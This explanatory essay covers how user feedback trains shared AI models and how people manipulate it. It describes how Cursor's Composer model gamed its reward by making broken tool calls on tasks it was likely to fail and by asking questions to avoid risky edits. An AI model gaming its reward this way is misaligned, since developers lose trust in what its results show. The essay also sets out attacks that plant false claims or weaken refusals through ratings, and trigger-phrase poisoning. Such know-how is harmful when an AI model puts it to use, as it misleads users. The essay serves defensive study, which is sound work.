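# How AI developers should respond to users who deliberately manipulate models through feedback

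## How user feedback changes a model, and who tries to steer it

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants train their models on users' reactions. When users tap a thumbs-up, correct a wrong answer or send an annoyed reply, a later version of the model gives more of the answers people liked and fewer of those they disliked. All users share that later version, so one person's rating can change the answers strangers get, which gives people a reason to fake ratings. Feedback manipulation means giving ratings, corrections or other reactions that don't reflect one's judgement of the answer, in order to change how a model behaves. A developer who suspects it can ignore the feedback, cap it or penalise the account, and has to decide how much to tell the user. Any of these responses can also affect users who rated honestly.

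### From a reaction to a new version

Explicit feedback is an evaluation the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a vote or a written correction. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people in May 2023 about the forms of explicit feedback in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs, 62.9% had compared a regenerated answer with the first one, and 29.0% had written a comment. The sample leaned young and interested in AI, and it does not represent ChatGPT's users in general, but as one would expect, more people had used the forms that take less effort.

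Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as an evaluation, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. Researchers keep finding more sources of it. The assistant in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) learns to give a higher rank to whichever product the customer went on to buy. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye behaviour, which counted for far more than answer length in a model that predicted people's preferences.

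*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one feedback signal in a live product. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. (The paper calls this implicit feedback, but it is explicit in the sense above because the user does it on purpose.) Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The team collected a million examples of answers with and without hearts, and oversampled those with hearts to make up 10% of the total. Hearts were therefore about a hundred times as common in the training data as in the chats, and fake hearts would have been overrepresented by the same factor.

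From these examples the team trained a reward model, a separate model that estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotations, scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety model 0.3, while the heart model had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, the first version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the second got 28% more. The second also began saying goodbye for no reason, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, compared with 0.72% of the baseline's.

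A developer could catch manipulators by filtering feedback before training on it. Meta did little filtering. Han and colleagues tried removing feedback that worked against safety, but saw only a marginal gain, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. This is a reasonable approach to people who want unsafe answers, but it would do little against someone using feedback to promote a brand of headphones.

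All of this is a form of preference tuning: training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Some developers do without the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected one y_l. For any answer y, let r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives y in reply to x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy from before training. Training then lowers the quantity

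−log σ(β [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

in which β is a positive constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, and the rejected one loses it. Sincerity appears nowhere in the formula. If a user marks the worse answer as the better, y_w and y_l trade places and the model moves the other way.

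OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help to teach its models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version goes through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions by staff, safety tests, and finally a trial with a small number of users before release. The trial's measures include thumbs ratings. User ratings can therefore affect both how a model is trained and how that training is evaluated, so the evaluation can miss a bias that the ratings introduced. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, although the update had done well in its trial.

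### Months or hours

Many developers retrain periodically, gathering feedback, training on it in a batch and releasing a new version weeks or months later. Online learning means updating a deployed model repeatedly, within hours or days, from what its users do. A talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference, described a range from training on a single batch of past data, to training on a daily batch, to updating the model between requests.

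Research systems such as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) already train agents on users' corrections and repeated questions while the agents work. If such an agent learns from and serves only its owner, a dishonest correction hurts nobody else, but when many people share the model, it can hurt the other users. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among the problems that teams need to solve before they routinely let a deployed model update itself.

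Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, has published how it uses user feedback to train its models. Its first such system was Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each round of releasing a model and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

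In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours. The editor records what users do with the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has got markedly worse. If nothing has, Cursor releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often.

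Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward rules. Cursor at first discarded every example containing an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to sustain with live users, because those users are trying to get work done and each trick becomes a kind of bug report. This argument assumes that users are sincere, so that their annoyance at a trick shows up in the data. If a user is the one gaming the reward, the data look like satisfaction instead.

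A five-hour retraining cycle mainly lets a manipulator find out sooner whether their dishonest ratings worked. On a system that retrains every few months, they wait that long to find out, and by then many other changes have gone into the model. With a five-hour cycle, they could try something in the morning, check in the evening and adjust. The effect of the manipulation may not last, though. Cursor trains almost entirely on reactions to the current version, so fake reactions to earlier versions drop out of the data, and honest reactions to the next version can undo their effect. Cursor also needs large batches because the signal is noisy, and one account supplies only a small part of the billions of tokens.

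Frequent updates give the developer less time to detect manipulation. Evidence that a dozen accounts are acting together may take days to build up, and by then the model has trained on their reactions several times. Nobody can read through the data for every version, so most of the checks have to be automatic, and automatic tests find only what somebody thought to test for. A planted preference for one software library, for example, might not lower a coding score at all. If each version only has to be about as good as the last, a slow change can also pass more than thirty checks a week. But frequent updates make damage easier to undo if somebody notices it soon, because the last good version is only hours old and a developer who drops the suspect data can release a replacement the same day. These are inferences from the update schedule, not observations of an attack.

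It is unclear whether the loop still runs. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a model the company released with SpaceXAI, describes curated data and reinforcement learning on a range of tasks but does not mention five-hour updates.

### Who manipulates, and who only seems to

Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but don't give a rate. People who give adversarial feedback have different aims. Pranksters want to see a well-known product say something absurd. Sellers want the model to recommend their products. A shopping assistant that learns from purchases is an obvious target, since a seller who pays for fake purchases might earn the money back from real ones. Political campaigners want the model to repeat their version of events to users who weren't looking for it. Unlike most pranksters, sellers and campaigners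 have reason to keep going for months and to stay unnoticed.

Other users try to weaken a model's refusals. They reward compliance and mark down refusals, hoping the next version will refuse less, rather than trying to talk the current one into a single forbidden answer. *SAFER* (2025) gives some reason to think this could work. In that study, flipping a small, well-chosen share of preference labels made a reward model worse at judging safety but barely changed how it judged ordinary chat. However, the researchers could edit the training data directly, which no user can.

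Organised protesters rate dishonestly to put pressure on the company, and may well announce it. Researchers do it to find out whether such ratings can manipulate a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got models to adopt false claims in laboratory training runs, using only the prompts and ratings available to an ordinary user. They conclude that three protections that gave developers reason to think user feedback was fairly safe are not enough: other users' ratings dilute any one person's, preference tuning seems to change tone more than knowledge, and users cannot write the answers they rate. A researcher who repeated the test on a live product would look much like a seller trying to manipulate the model in the logs.

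Honest users can produce ratings just as odd, because some have unusual tastes or needs. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model judge whether complaints from real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. 47.9% passed. A complaint would typically fail if, for example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that about half of ordinary complaints would push a shared model toward behavior other users don't want.

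Other honest users judge badly, rewarding a confident wrong answer or punishing a correct refusal. Han and colleagues at Meta found that their heart model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because people tend not to react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Feedback from these users pushes in the same direction as feedback from someone deliberately trying to weaken refusals, and there are presumably far more of these users.

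A manipulator differs from all of these people in intent, which does not appear in the logs, where their clicks look the same. *UPSHIFT* (2026), on learning individual preferences from chats, spells out an assumption that developers usually make without stating it. Let R(y, x) be the satisfaction a user gets from response y to request x, which no algorithm can observe directly. The assumption is that when a user gives feedback, R(next response, x) − R(previous response, x) is above zero on average, because people intervene to get something they will like better. A manipulator breaks this assumption by rewarding an answer they want other people to get, whatever they think of it themselves.

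User feedback is ambiguous even when users are honest. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live reactions, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only stepped away from the keyboard. A follow-up message may be a complaint or just the next step of the task. Researchers disagree about how useful such signals are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of follow-ups helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges used for scoring, which often failed to prefer the answer that had fixed the problem. Explicit ratings are clearer but can still be wrong. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT's users could not change a rating after giving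 it, so accidental ratings stayed in the record along with any deliberately false ones.

### Four responses and their cost to the innocent

A developer who acts on evidence like this will sometimes flag honest users or honest ratings as manipulative. How much harm these false positives do depends on how the developer responds.

Discounting means giving a user's feedback less weight in training, or none, without otherwise restricting the account. An innocent user whose feedback is discounted loses influence over how the product develops, probably without ever finding out. A rate limit caps how much feedback one account may give, or how much of it the developer counts, in a given period. It most affects people who rate often, and there are many of them. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 53.3% of those who used the thumb buttons rated answers in at least about half of their sessions.

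An account sanction is a penalty on the account itself, which can be a warning, throttling (slower or reduced service), suspension or a ban. A mistaken warning irritates an innocent user, while a mistaken ban can take away their past conversations and a tool they need for work. Transparency is how much a developer tells users about its rules, suspicions and penalties. Its opposite is the secret restriction, a penalty the developer hides from the user, such as silently ignoring their votes. Transparency can indirectly harm innocent users if it helps manipulators adapt and leaves everyone with a worse model, but secrecy takes away innocent users' chance to notice a mistake and appeal.

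## Theory: combining ratings from people who may lie

A developer would not need to find dishonest raters if raters gained nothing by lying. Economists call a rule for combining people's reports strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. They developed the idea for elections, but it also applies to preference tuning, which turns many people's reports into one model. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference tuning often works like a Borda count, a voting method in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

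The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three raters compare four answers, A, B, C and D. Two of them honestly rank B first, then A, C and D. The third prefers A, then B, C and D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. But if the third rater marks B as worse than C and D, B's score falls to 6 and A wins. The third rater has to lie in only two of six comparisons, each between B and an answer that had no chance of winning.

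### Means and medians

Averaging scores has the same weakness. Suppose five people report how much humour they want in a model's answers, and each is happier the closer the result is to their own taste. Their honest scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the mean is 0.34. The person who wants 0.5 can raise the mean to exactly that by reporting 1.3. Reporting 5 would raise it to 1.24.

The median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, is 0.3. It stays at 0.3 whether the last person reports 0.5, 1.3 or 5, because all three are above the middle. Someone who wants more than the median can move it only by claiming to want less, which takes the result further from their ideal. The median is therefore strategyproof, as long as everyone has a single ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it.

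People can exaggerate their preferences even with a thumbs-up button, which doesn't let them report a 5, because developers infer the strength of a preference from how consistently someone shows it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption in preference tuning, a person whose preference for one answer over another has strength s chooses that answer with probability σ(s), where σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula. With a strength of 0.5 they choose it 62% of the time, and with a strength of 5 they choose it 99% of the time. A rater with a weak preference can therefore exaggerate it by choosing the same answer every time.

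### One strategic rater among many

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what such misreporting can do to a model. They imagine k raters who each compare n pairs of answers from a fixed list. Each answer has d numerical features, which might include concision or friendliness, and each rater gives each feature a weight. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The developer estimates the weights from the comparisons and tries to maximize the raters' average satisfaction. A strategic rater invents false weights and judges every pair as a person with those weights would.

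An example with two raters shows how one can gain by lying. Say that the first cares only about concision and has the weights (1, 0), while the second cares only about friendliness and has the weights (0, 1). Answer a scores ½ on both features. Answer b scores ¾ on concision and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, a gives a total satisfaction of ½ + ½ = 1 and b gives ¾ + 0 = ¾, so the model learns to give a. Now the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness and reports (1, −1). Under the reported weights, a totals 0 + ½ = ½ and b still totals ¾, so the model learns to give b. The liar's real satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to 0. A similar example shows that a rater can also gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the model to please the least satisfied rater instead of the average one.

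In the worst case, a single liar does far more harm. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, all but one of the raters mildly like one feature, and nobody cares about another. The remaining rater claims to care about the irrelevant feature as strongly as the method allows. This claim outweighs everybody else's preferences combined, so the model switches to an answer that is worthless to them and almost worthless to the liar. The example depends on the honest preferences being very weak. With 101 raters, each honest preference is only a hundredth as strong as the method allows. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee protection against one liar, but a developer can't tell from the example how often real ratings come close to this case.

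### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no rule can both remove the incentive to lie and guarantee a good model. For any strategyproof rule (one that removes this incentive), there are cases in which k raters get at most 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would give them, which is 1% for 100 raters.

The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If at least three candidates can win and the voting rule involves no randomness, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter. Suppose the dictator likes a slightly more than b, while everyone else loves b and gets almost nothing from a. The rule picks a, and total satisfaction is about 1, though b would have brought it to nearly k. Choosing the dictator by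 lottery doesn't solve this. If every rater has a different favourite but they all share a second choice they like almost as much, the lottery never picks the answer that would please everyone.

A developer can act as the dictator by ignoring users' ratings and training on its own staff's judgement. No user can then gain by lying, but the model also learns nothing from users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round their own theorem partly by assuming more about the answers. In their method, the pessimistic median, the developer estimates each rater's weights separately, and a range of other weights that fit that rater's comparisons about as well. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across raters. This median is uncertain because the individual weights are. The developer therefore scores every possible model by the least favourable median the ranges allow, and picks the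 model with the best score.

This works if the developer can adjust every feature independently of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible of each feature whose median weight is negative. Suppose a rater likes friendliness but the median weight on it is negative. The rater's weight is already above the median, so exaggerating it doesn't change the median. If the developer knew the weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. But the developer has to estimate them, and an error can give a median the wrong sign, which lets raters gain a little by lying. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

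Chatbots don't fit these assumptions well. Features are rarely independent, since making an answer much shorter usually removes detail. The guarantee also weakens when a rater's comparisons don't cover the whole range of things the model might do. Raters working through a fixed list can't affect that coverage, but users can, because they write their own prompts. The median also has to be close to the mean, and it isn't when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly dislike.

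The method also needs a lot of data from each rater. The upper bound on how far the model can fall short of the best one includes a term proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as the number of raters, k, increases, and a term proportional to k√(d/n), which grows unless each rater also makes more comparisons, n. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. A real system may do better than the bound, but the bound guarantees very little for a product with millions of users who each rate a handful of answers. It is much more useful for a small panel of diligent raters.

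### When ordinary training is already strategyproof

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons without tracking who made which. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found conditions under which this is strategyproof with no special method. They also use weighted features, and prove that pooled training leaves every rater as well off, on average, as if the model answered each prompt by picking a rater at random and giving the answer that rater chose. Suppose that raters always choose the answer they prefer. A rater's choice then matters only when that rater is picked, and it decides which of two answers the model gives, so a false choice would get the rater the answer they like less.

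One person's lie has less effect here than in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples because the developer uses the reports to make the model give competing answers roughly in proportion to their support, so a lie shifts the proportions only slightly. In their examples, the model always gives the answer with the highest total, so a lie that changes which answer ranks highest completely changes what the model says. Meta's approach of pushing its chatbot towards whichever answer scores highest looks closer to those examples.

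Other conditions are hard to meet. Real people waver, and someone who honestly chooses an answer 62% of the time would gain influence by choosing it every time. Prompts have to occur as often in training as they do in use. The developer has to fix each rater's share of the comparisons in advance, but chatbot users decide for themselves how often to rate, and someone who rates twice as often is twice as likely to win the lottery. This is a reason to limit how often each account can rate, which would stop any one account from taking a much larger share than the others.

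The lottery can also produce bad choices. If a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the lottery mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that total satisfaction can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. But when they examined real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 people), the lottery lost only a limited share of the possible satisfaction, because such lopsided disagreements didn't arise. The worst cases in these theorems may therefore be rare among honest raters, but a manipulator can try to create one.

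### Fake accounts

All these rules treat each account as a person. Suppose the five people who scored humour stay honest, and somebody adds fake accounts that each report 5.

| Fake accounts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 2.88 | 5 |

With up to four fakes, the median cannot exceed the highest honest score. With five, it is halfway between an honest score and a fake one. With six, the manipulator sets the median, and the developer would have done better with the mean. The median therefore protects against fakes only while they are a minority.

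*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a large network with no central authority cannot prevent fake accounts under realistic conditions. The network can test whether two accounts belong to different people by giving each a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as computing power. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten people. And unless every account takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can finish it for one account and start again for the next, without limit. Having existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because a large enough group of attackers can vouch for any number of fake accounts. Douceur adds that the share of attackers a system can withstand falls in proportion to the number of accounts each attacker runs. If each runs ten, attackers can outvote everyone else in a median once they make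 up more than one in eleven of the people rating.

An AI developer is a central authority, so Douceur's proof doesn't rule out stopping fake accounts. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate them completely, but Douceur gives no method for making sure each person gets just one certificate. That is the hard part for a company whose users sign up online.

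Penalties deter people much less if they can replace their accounts for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game in which players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name. If names are permanent, players can punish individual cheats, which makes cooperating in everyone's interest, but if names are free, a cheat can return under a new name and look like any other newcomer.

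The players could agree that everyone will stop cooperating for good after a single offence. That would deter any rational cheat, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that with even a few such players or mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record.

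For feedback, this means giving a new account's ratings little weight at first, which disadvantages honest newcomers. It also implies that a ban does limited harm to a manipulator who can open another account, since they lose only the old one's standing and have to build it up again. Friedman and Resnick suggest two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets the system trust newcomers but excludes people who would gain little from joining. The other is a certificate provider that could use encryption to give each person a single pseudonym per community, which they could never replace and which would not reveal who they were.

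### Letting accounts earn their influence

A developer who gives all new accounts a low weight wastes the ratings of the honest ones. The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami describe in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), lets accounts gain weight by proving useful. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item, such as a book or film, and adjust that prediction with each rating from somebody else. When the user rates the item, the system can check whether each adjustment made the prediction better or worse. Accounts gain credit for improvements and lose it for harm. On the next item, the limiter caps each account's influence so that it can do no more harm than its credit so far plus a small allowance of c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the developer wants to withstand, and c is the total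 damage the developer will accept from them.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so the allowance is 0.01. An account that has improved predictions by a total of 0.2 can do at most 0.21 of harm on the next item. Its net harm can never exceed 0.01, and 100 fake accounts together can never do more than 1 of net harm. A manipulator can still build up credit with honest ratings and use it all on one lie, but by then the account has helped the system almost as much as the lie can harm it.

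Honest raters also start with the small allowance, so the system ignores some of what they know. The information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). If c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 doubles this limit. Resnick and Sami also prove that any method with the same protection must, in the worst case, lose an amount of this order, because an informed rater looks much like a random guesser until many ratings have come in. If one person can open unlimited accounts, a protected system has to ignore everyone. The harder it is to open fake accounts, the less honest feedback a developer has to throw away.

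It would be hard to use the limiter on a chatbot. Resnick and Sami measure only a rating's immediate effect on one prediction, and warn that an attacker could exploit its effects on later ones. In a trained model, nearly all of a rating's effects are on later answers, because the rating changes the weights that the model uses for every answer. The method also needs a trustworthy standard for judging ratings. In a recommender system, the user who receives the prediction provides that standard. For a model that everyone shares, the obvious standard is later ratings from users in general, but fake accounts could supply those too.

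Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, judge raters against facts instead. In each round of training, every rater reports a probability that one answer is right and another wrong, for example about whether a road is congested. The platform takes an average of the reports, weighted by rater, and trains the model on the result with DPO. Later it learns the truth, perhaps from sensors in the road, and multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × (report − truth)², averaged over the questions in that round, where the truth is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number.

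The square makes honesty the best policy. If a rater believes that the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. A rater who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.28 by reporting 0.8. Cruder rules can reward lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 for anything else. The same rater would then expect a weight of 0.3 from honesty and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

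They also show why some familiar methods fail over many rounds. If the platform trusts raters who tend to agree with the majority, raters can gain weight by copying the majority. Taking the median encourages honesty but never gives extra weight to a consistently accurate rater. Under Hao and Duan's own rule, the average gap between the platform's error and the best single rater's is at most 3√(ln N / 2T) for N raters and T rounds. For 50 raters and weekly rounds, this bound is 0.58 after a year, which is weak because the largest possible error is 1. With a round every five hours, like Cursor's updates, the bound would be 0.10. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The rule also did better than the alternatives when Hao and Duan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy.

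The rule tolerates some mistakes in the checking, but it needs something to check ratings against. That might exist for code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but nobody can look up whether an answer had the right tone. Hao and Duan also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. A headphone seller could instead answer checkable questions honestly for months to build up weight, then use it to lie about headphones.

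### Raters who want disruption

Most of these proofs concern people who have a definite goal and pursue it rationally. An and Du note that classical rules of this kind often rest on strong assumptions about rationality that fail in practice. Sellers and political campaigners probably fit the assumptions fairly well, since they have a goal and can judge whether lying is worth it, but it is less clear whether pranksters do.

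If we describe a prankster as a rater who gives a high weight to absurdity, the definition of strategyproofness still applies. The prankster's best strategy is then to report that taste accurately by upvoting nonsense, and a developer who maximises average satisfaction would count their amusement as a benefit. Strategyproofness removes the reason to misreport a preference, so it doesn't help against people who actually want a worse model. If the prankster enjoys sabotage regardless of the outcome, incentives that work through the outcome won't influence them. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversarial corruption, which assumes that some share of the data is bad without explaining why.

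Caps on influence are more reliable because they don't depend on the rater's motive. A minority of fake accounts can't push a median beyond the honest scores, whether their owner wants money or fun. Friedman and Resnick allow for malicious players who like to see others suffer, and find it hard to imagine that nobody would topple a fragile system for fun. Hao and Duan's rule would also reduce a careless prankster's influence. With 50 raters and weekly rounds, α is about 0.26, so someone who is confidently wrong every time keeps only 5% of their original weight after ten rounds.

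But a new account could undo that. In Hao and Duan's basic set-up, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and weights never rise, so a newcomer who also started at 1 would outweigh honest raters who had been there for months. The developer would have to start newcomers lower, which is another way of imposing dues on them.

Resnick and Sami expect attackers to lose interest once the damage they can do is small. This is plausible for a seller, who needs to change many recommendations to make money, but a prankster may need to change only one. Van Roy and Yan describe a 2002 incident in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that people who looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist also saw a sex manual for gay men. They suspect the motive may not have been commercial. The influence limiter restricts the total error across all predictions, and one absurd pairing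 in a huge catalogue would barely add to it.

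## Experiments on how much damage a few accounts can do

Hilel and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how many dishonest ratings it takes to change what a real language model says, a number none of these proofs gives. Their attacker, like any user, could only write prompts and rate answers. The team first posted the study in July 2025 and has since revised and retitled it.

### Planting an invented animal

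The first tests were about the "wag", an animal the researchers made up. The attacker wrote prompts that the model would sometimes answer with a false claim about wags and sometimes with an ordinary answer, then rated the false claims up or the ordinary answers down. The researchers aimed for roughly equal chances of each, because the attacker can't reward a false claim the model never makes, and rewarding one it always makes would change little.

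They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs buttons because it can learn from one rated answer at a time, while DPO needs pairs. KTO lowers the quantity

1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z])

in which f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ, β and r mean the same as in the DPO formula. The remaining term, z, measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall from the frozen copy's. A thumbs-up makes the answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

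The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary ratings from a public collection. Before and after training, Hilel and colleagues gave the model pairs of statements about the invented animal, one false and one ordinary, and checked which it assigned a higher probability. The model assigned the false statement a higher probability in 5% of pairs before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the question that other users would later ask. The figure was 97% for an attacker who could write the training examples directly, which users cannot do.

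The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam stayed at around 60%, so a developer who relied on such exams before a release would not have noticed a problem. One person could probably give 200 ratings in a day or two without any fake accounts.

### Number and share

On a popular product, though, 200 ratings would be a tiny fraction of the total rather than 10%. If the damage depended only on the share of bad ratings, any one user could do little harm to a large company's model.

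Hilel and colleagues tested how far bad ratings could push a model to favour four false financial headlines, one of which reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day. They varied the number of bad ratings from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, and ran the training 240 times for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 bad ones raised the rate at which the model favoured the false headline from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same 1,000 bad ones raised it from 32% to 73%. The share of bad ratings fell from 33% to 9%, but the effect shrank only from 58 percentage points to 41.

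The likely reason is that the ordinary ratings were about other things. A thumbs-up for a pasta recipe changes the model's weights a little, but has no consistent effect on its answers about the stock market. The bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, so their combined effect depends mainly on how many there are. In the previous section's voting examples, honest raters judged the same answers as the liar and pulled the result back, but here nobody was giving honest ratings to answers about wags. If this explanation is right, manipulators should do best on obscure subjects. For example, a seller would find it easier to plant claims about a little-known brand of headphones than about a famous one that thousands of honest users discuss.

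The experiment probably makes dilution look weaker than it would be in practice. Zephyr had already been trained on the public ratings, so they were unlikely to change it much. Many developers also train on only a sample of their feedback. If 250 of 10 million ratings are bad and the developer picks a million at random, only about 25 bad ratings will be included. Honest feedback therefore dilutes the attack if it arrives before the sampling. Oversampling a rare signal, as Meta did with hearts, helps the manipulator.

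Developers should probably set limits as absolute numbers rather than percentages. A rule that flags any account with more than 1% of all ratings would catch nobody on a large product. Counting at most 20 ratings per account would force a manipulator who needs 200 to run ten accounts.

Experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, give stronger evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean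 text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success also depended on the number of bad examples in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to ratings, because attacking pretraining data is much easier. Souly and colleagues wrote the planted documents themselves, at an average of 1,680 tokens each, whereas a user giving ratings can only approve or disapprove of what the model wrote. Souly and colleagues' models also misbehaved only after a trigger phrase that never appeared in the clean text, so training on that text didn't counteract what the models learned from the planted documents. A manipulator who wants to influence strangers can't count on them to type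 a secret phrase, although the name of an obscure product might serve as one.

In another way, ratings are the better route for an attacker, because they usually come in near the end of training, when less training is left to undo their effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened behaviour planted during pretraining, though they didn't test whether it would survive the full training that companies do before release. The disadvantage of ratings for an attacker is that a developer can trace each one to an account, which is rarely possible with a web page.

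Adding clean data can even increase the damage. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael and answered with names that fell out of use long ago. When Michael asked about other subjects, the models answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. But when the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, while staying low for everyone else.

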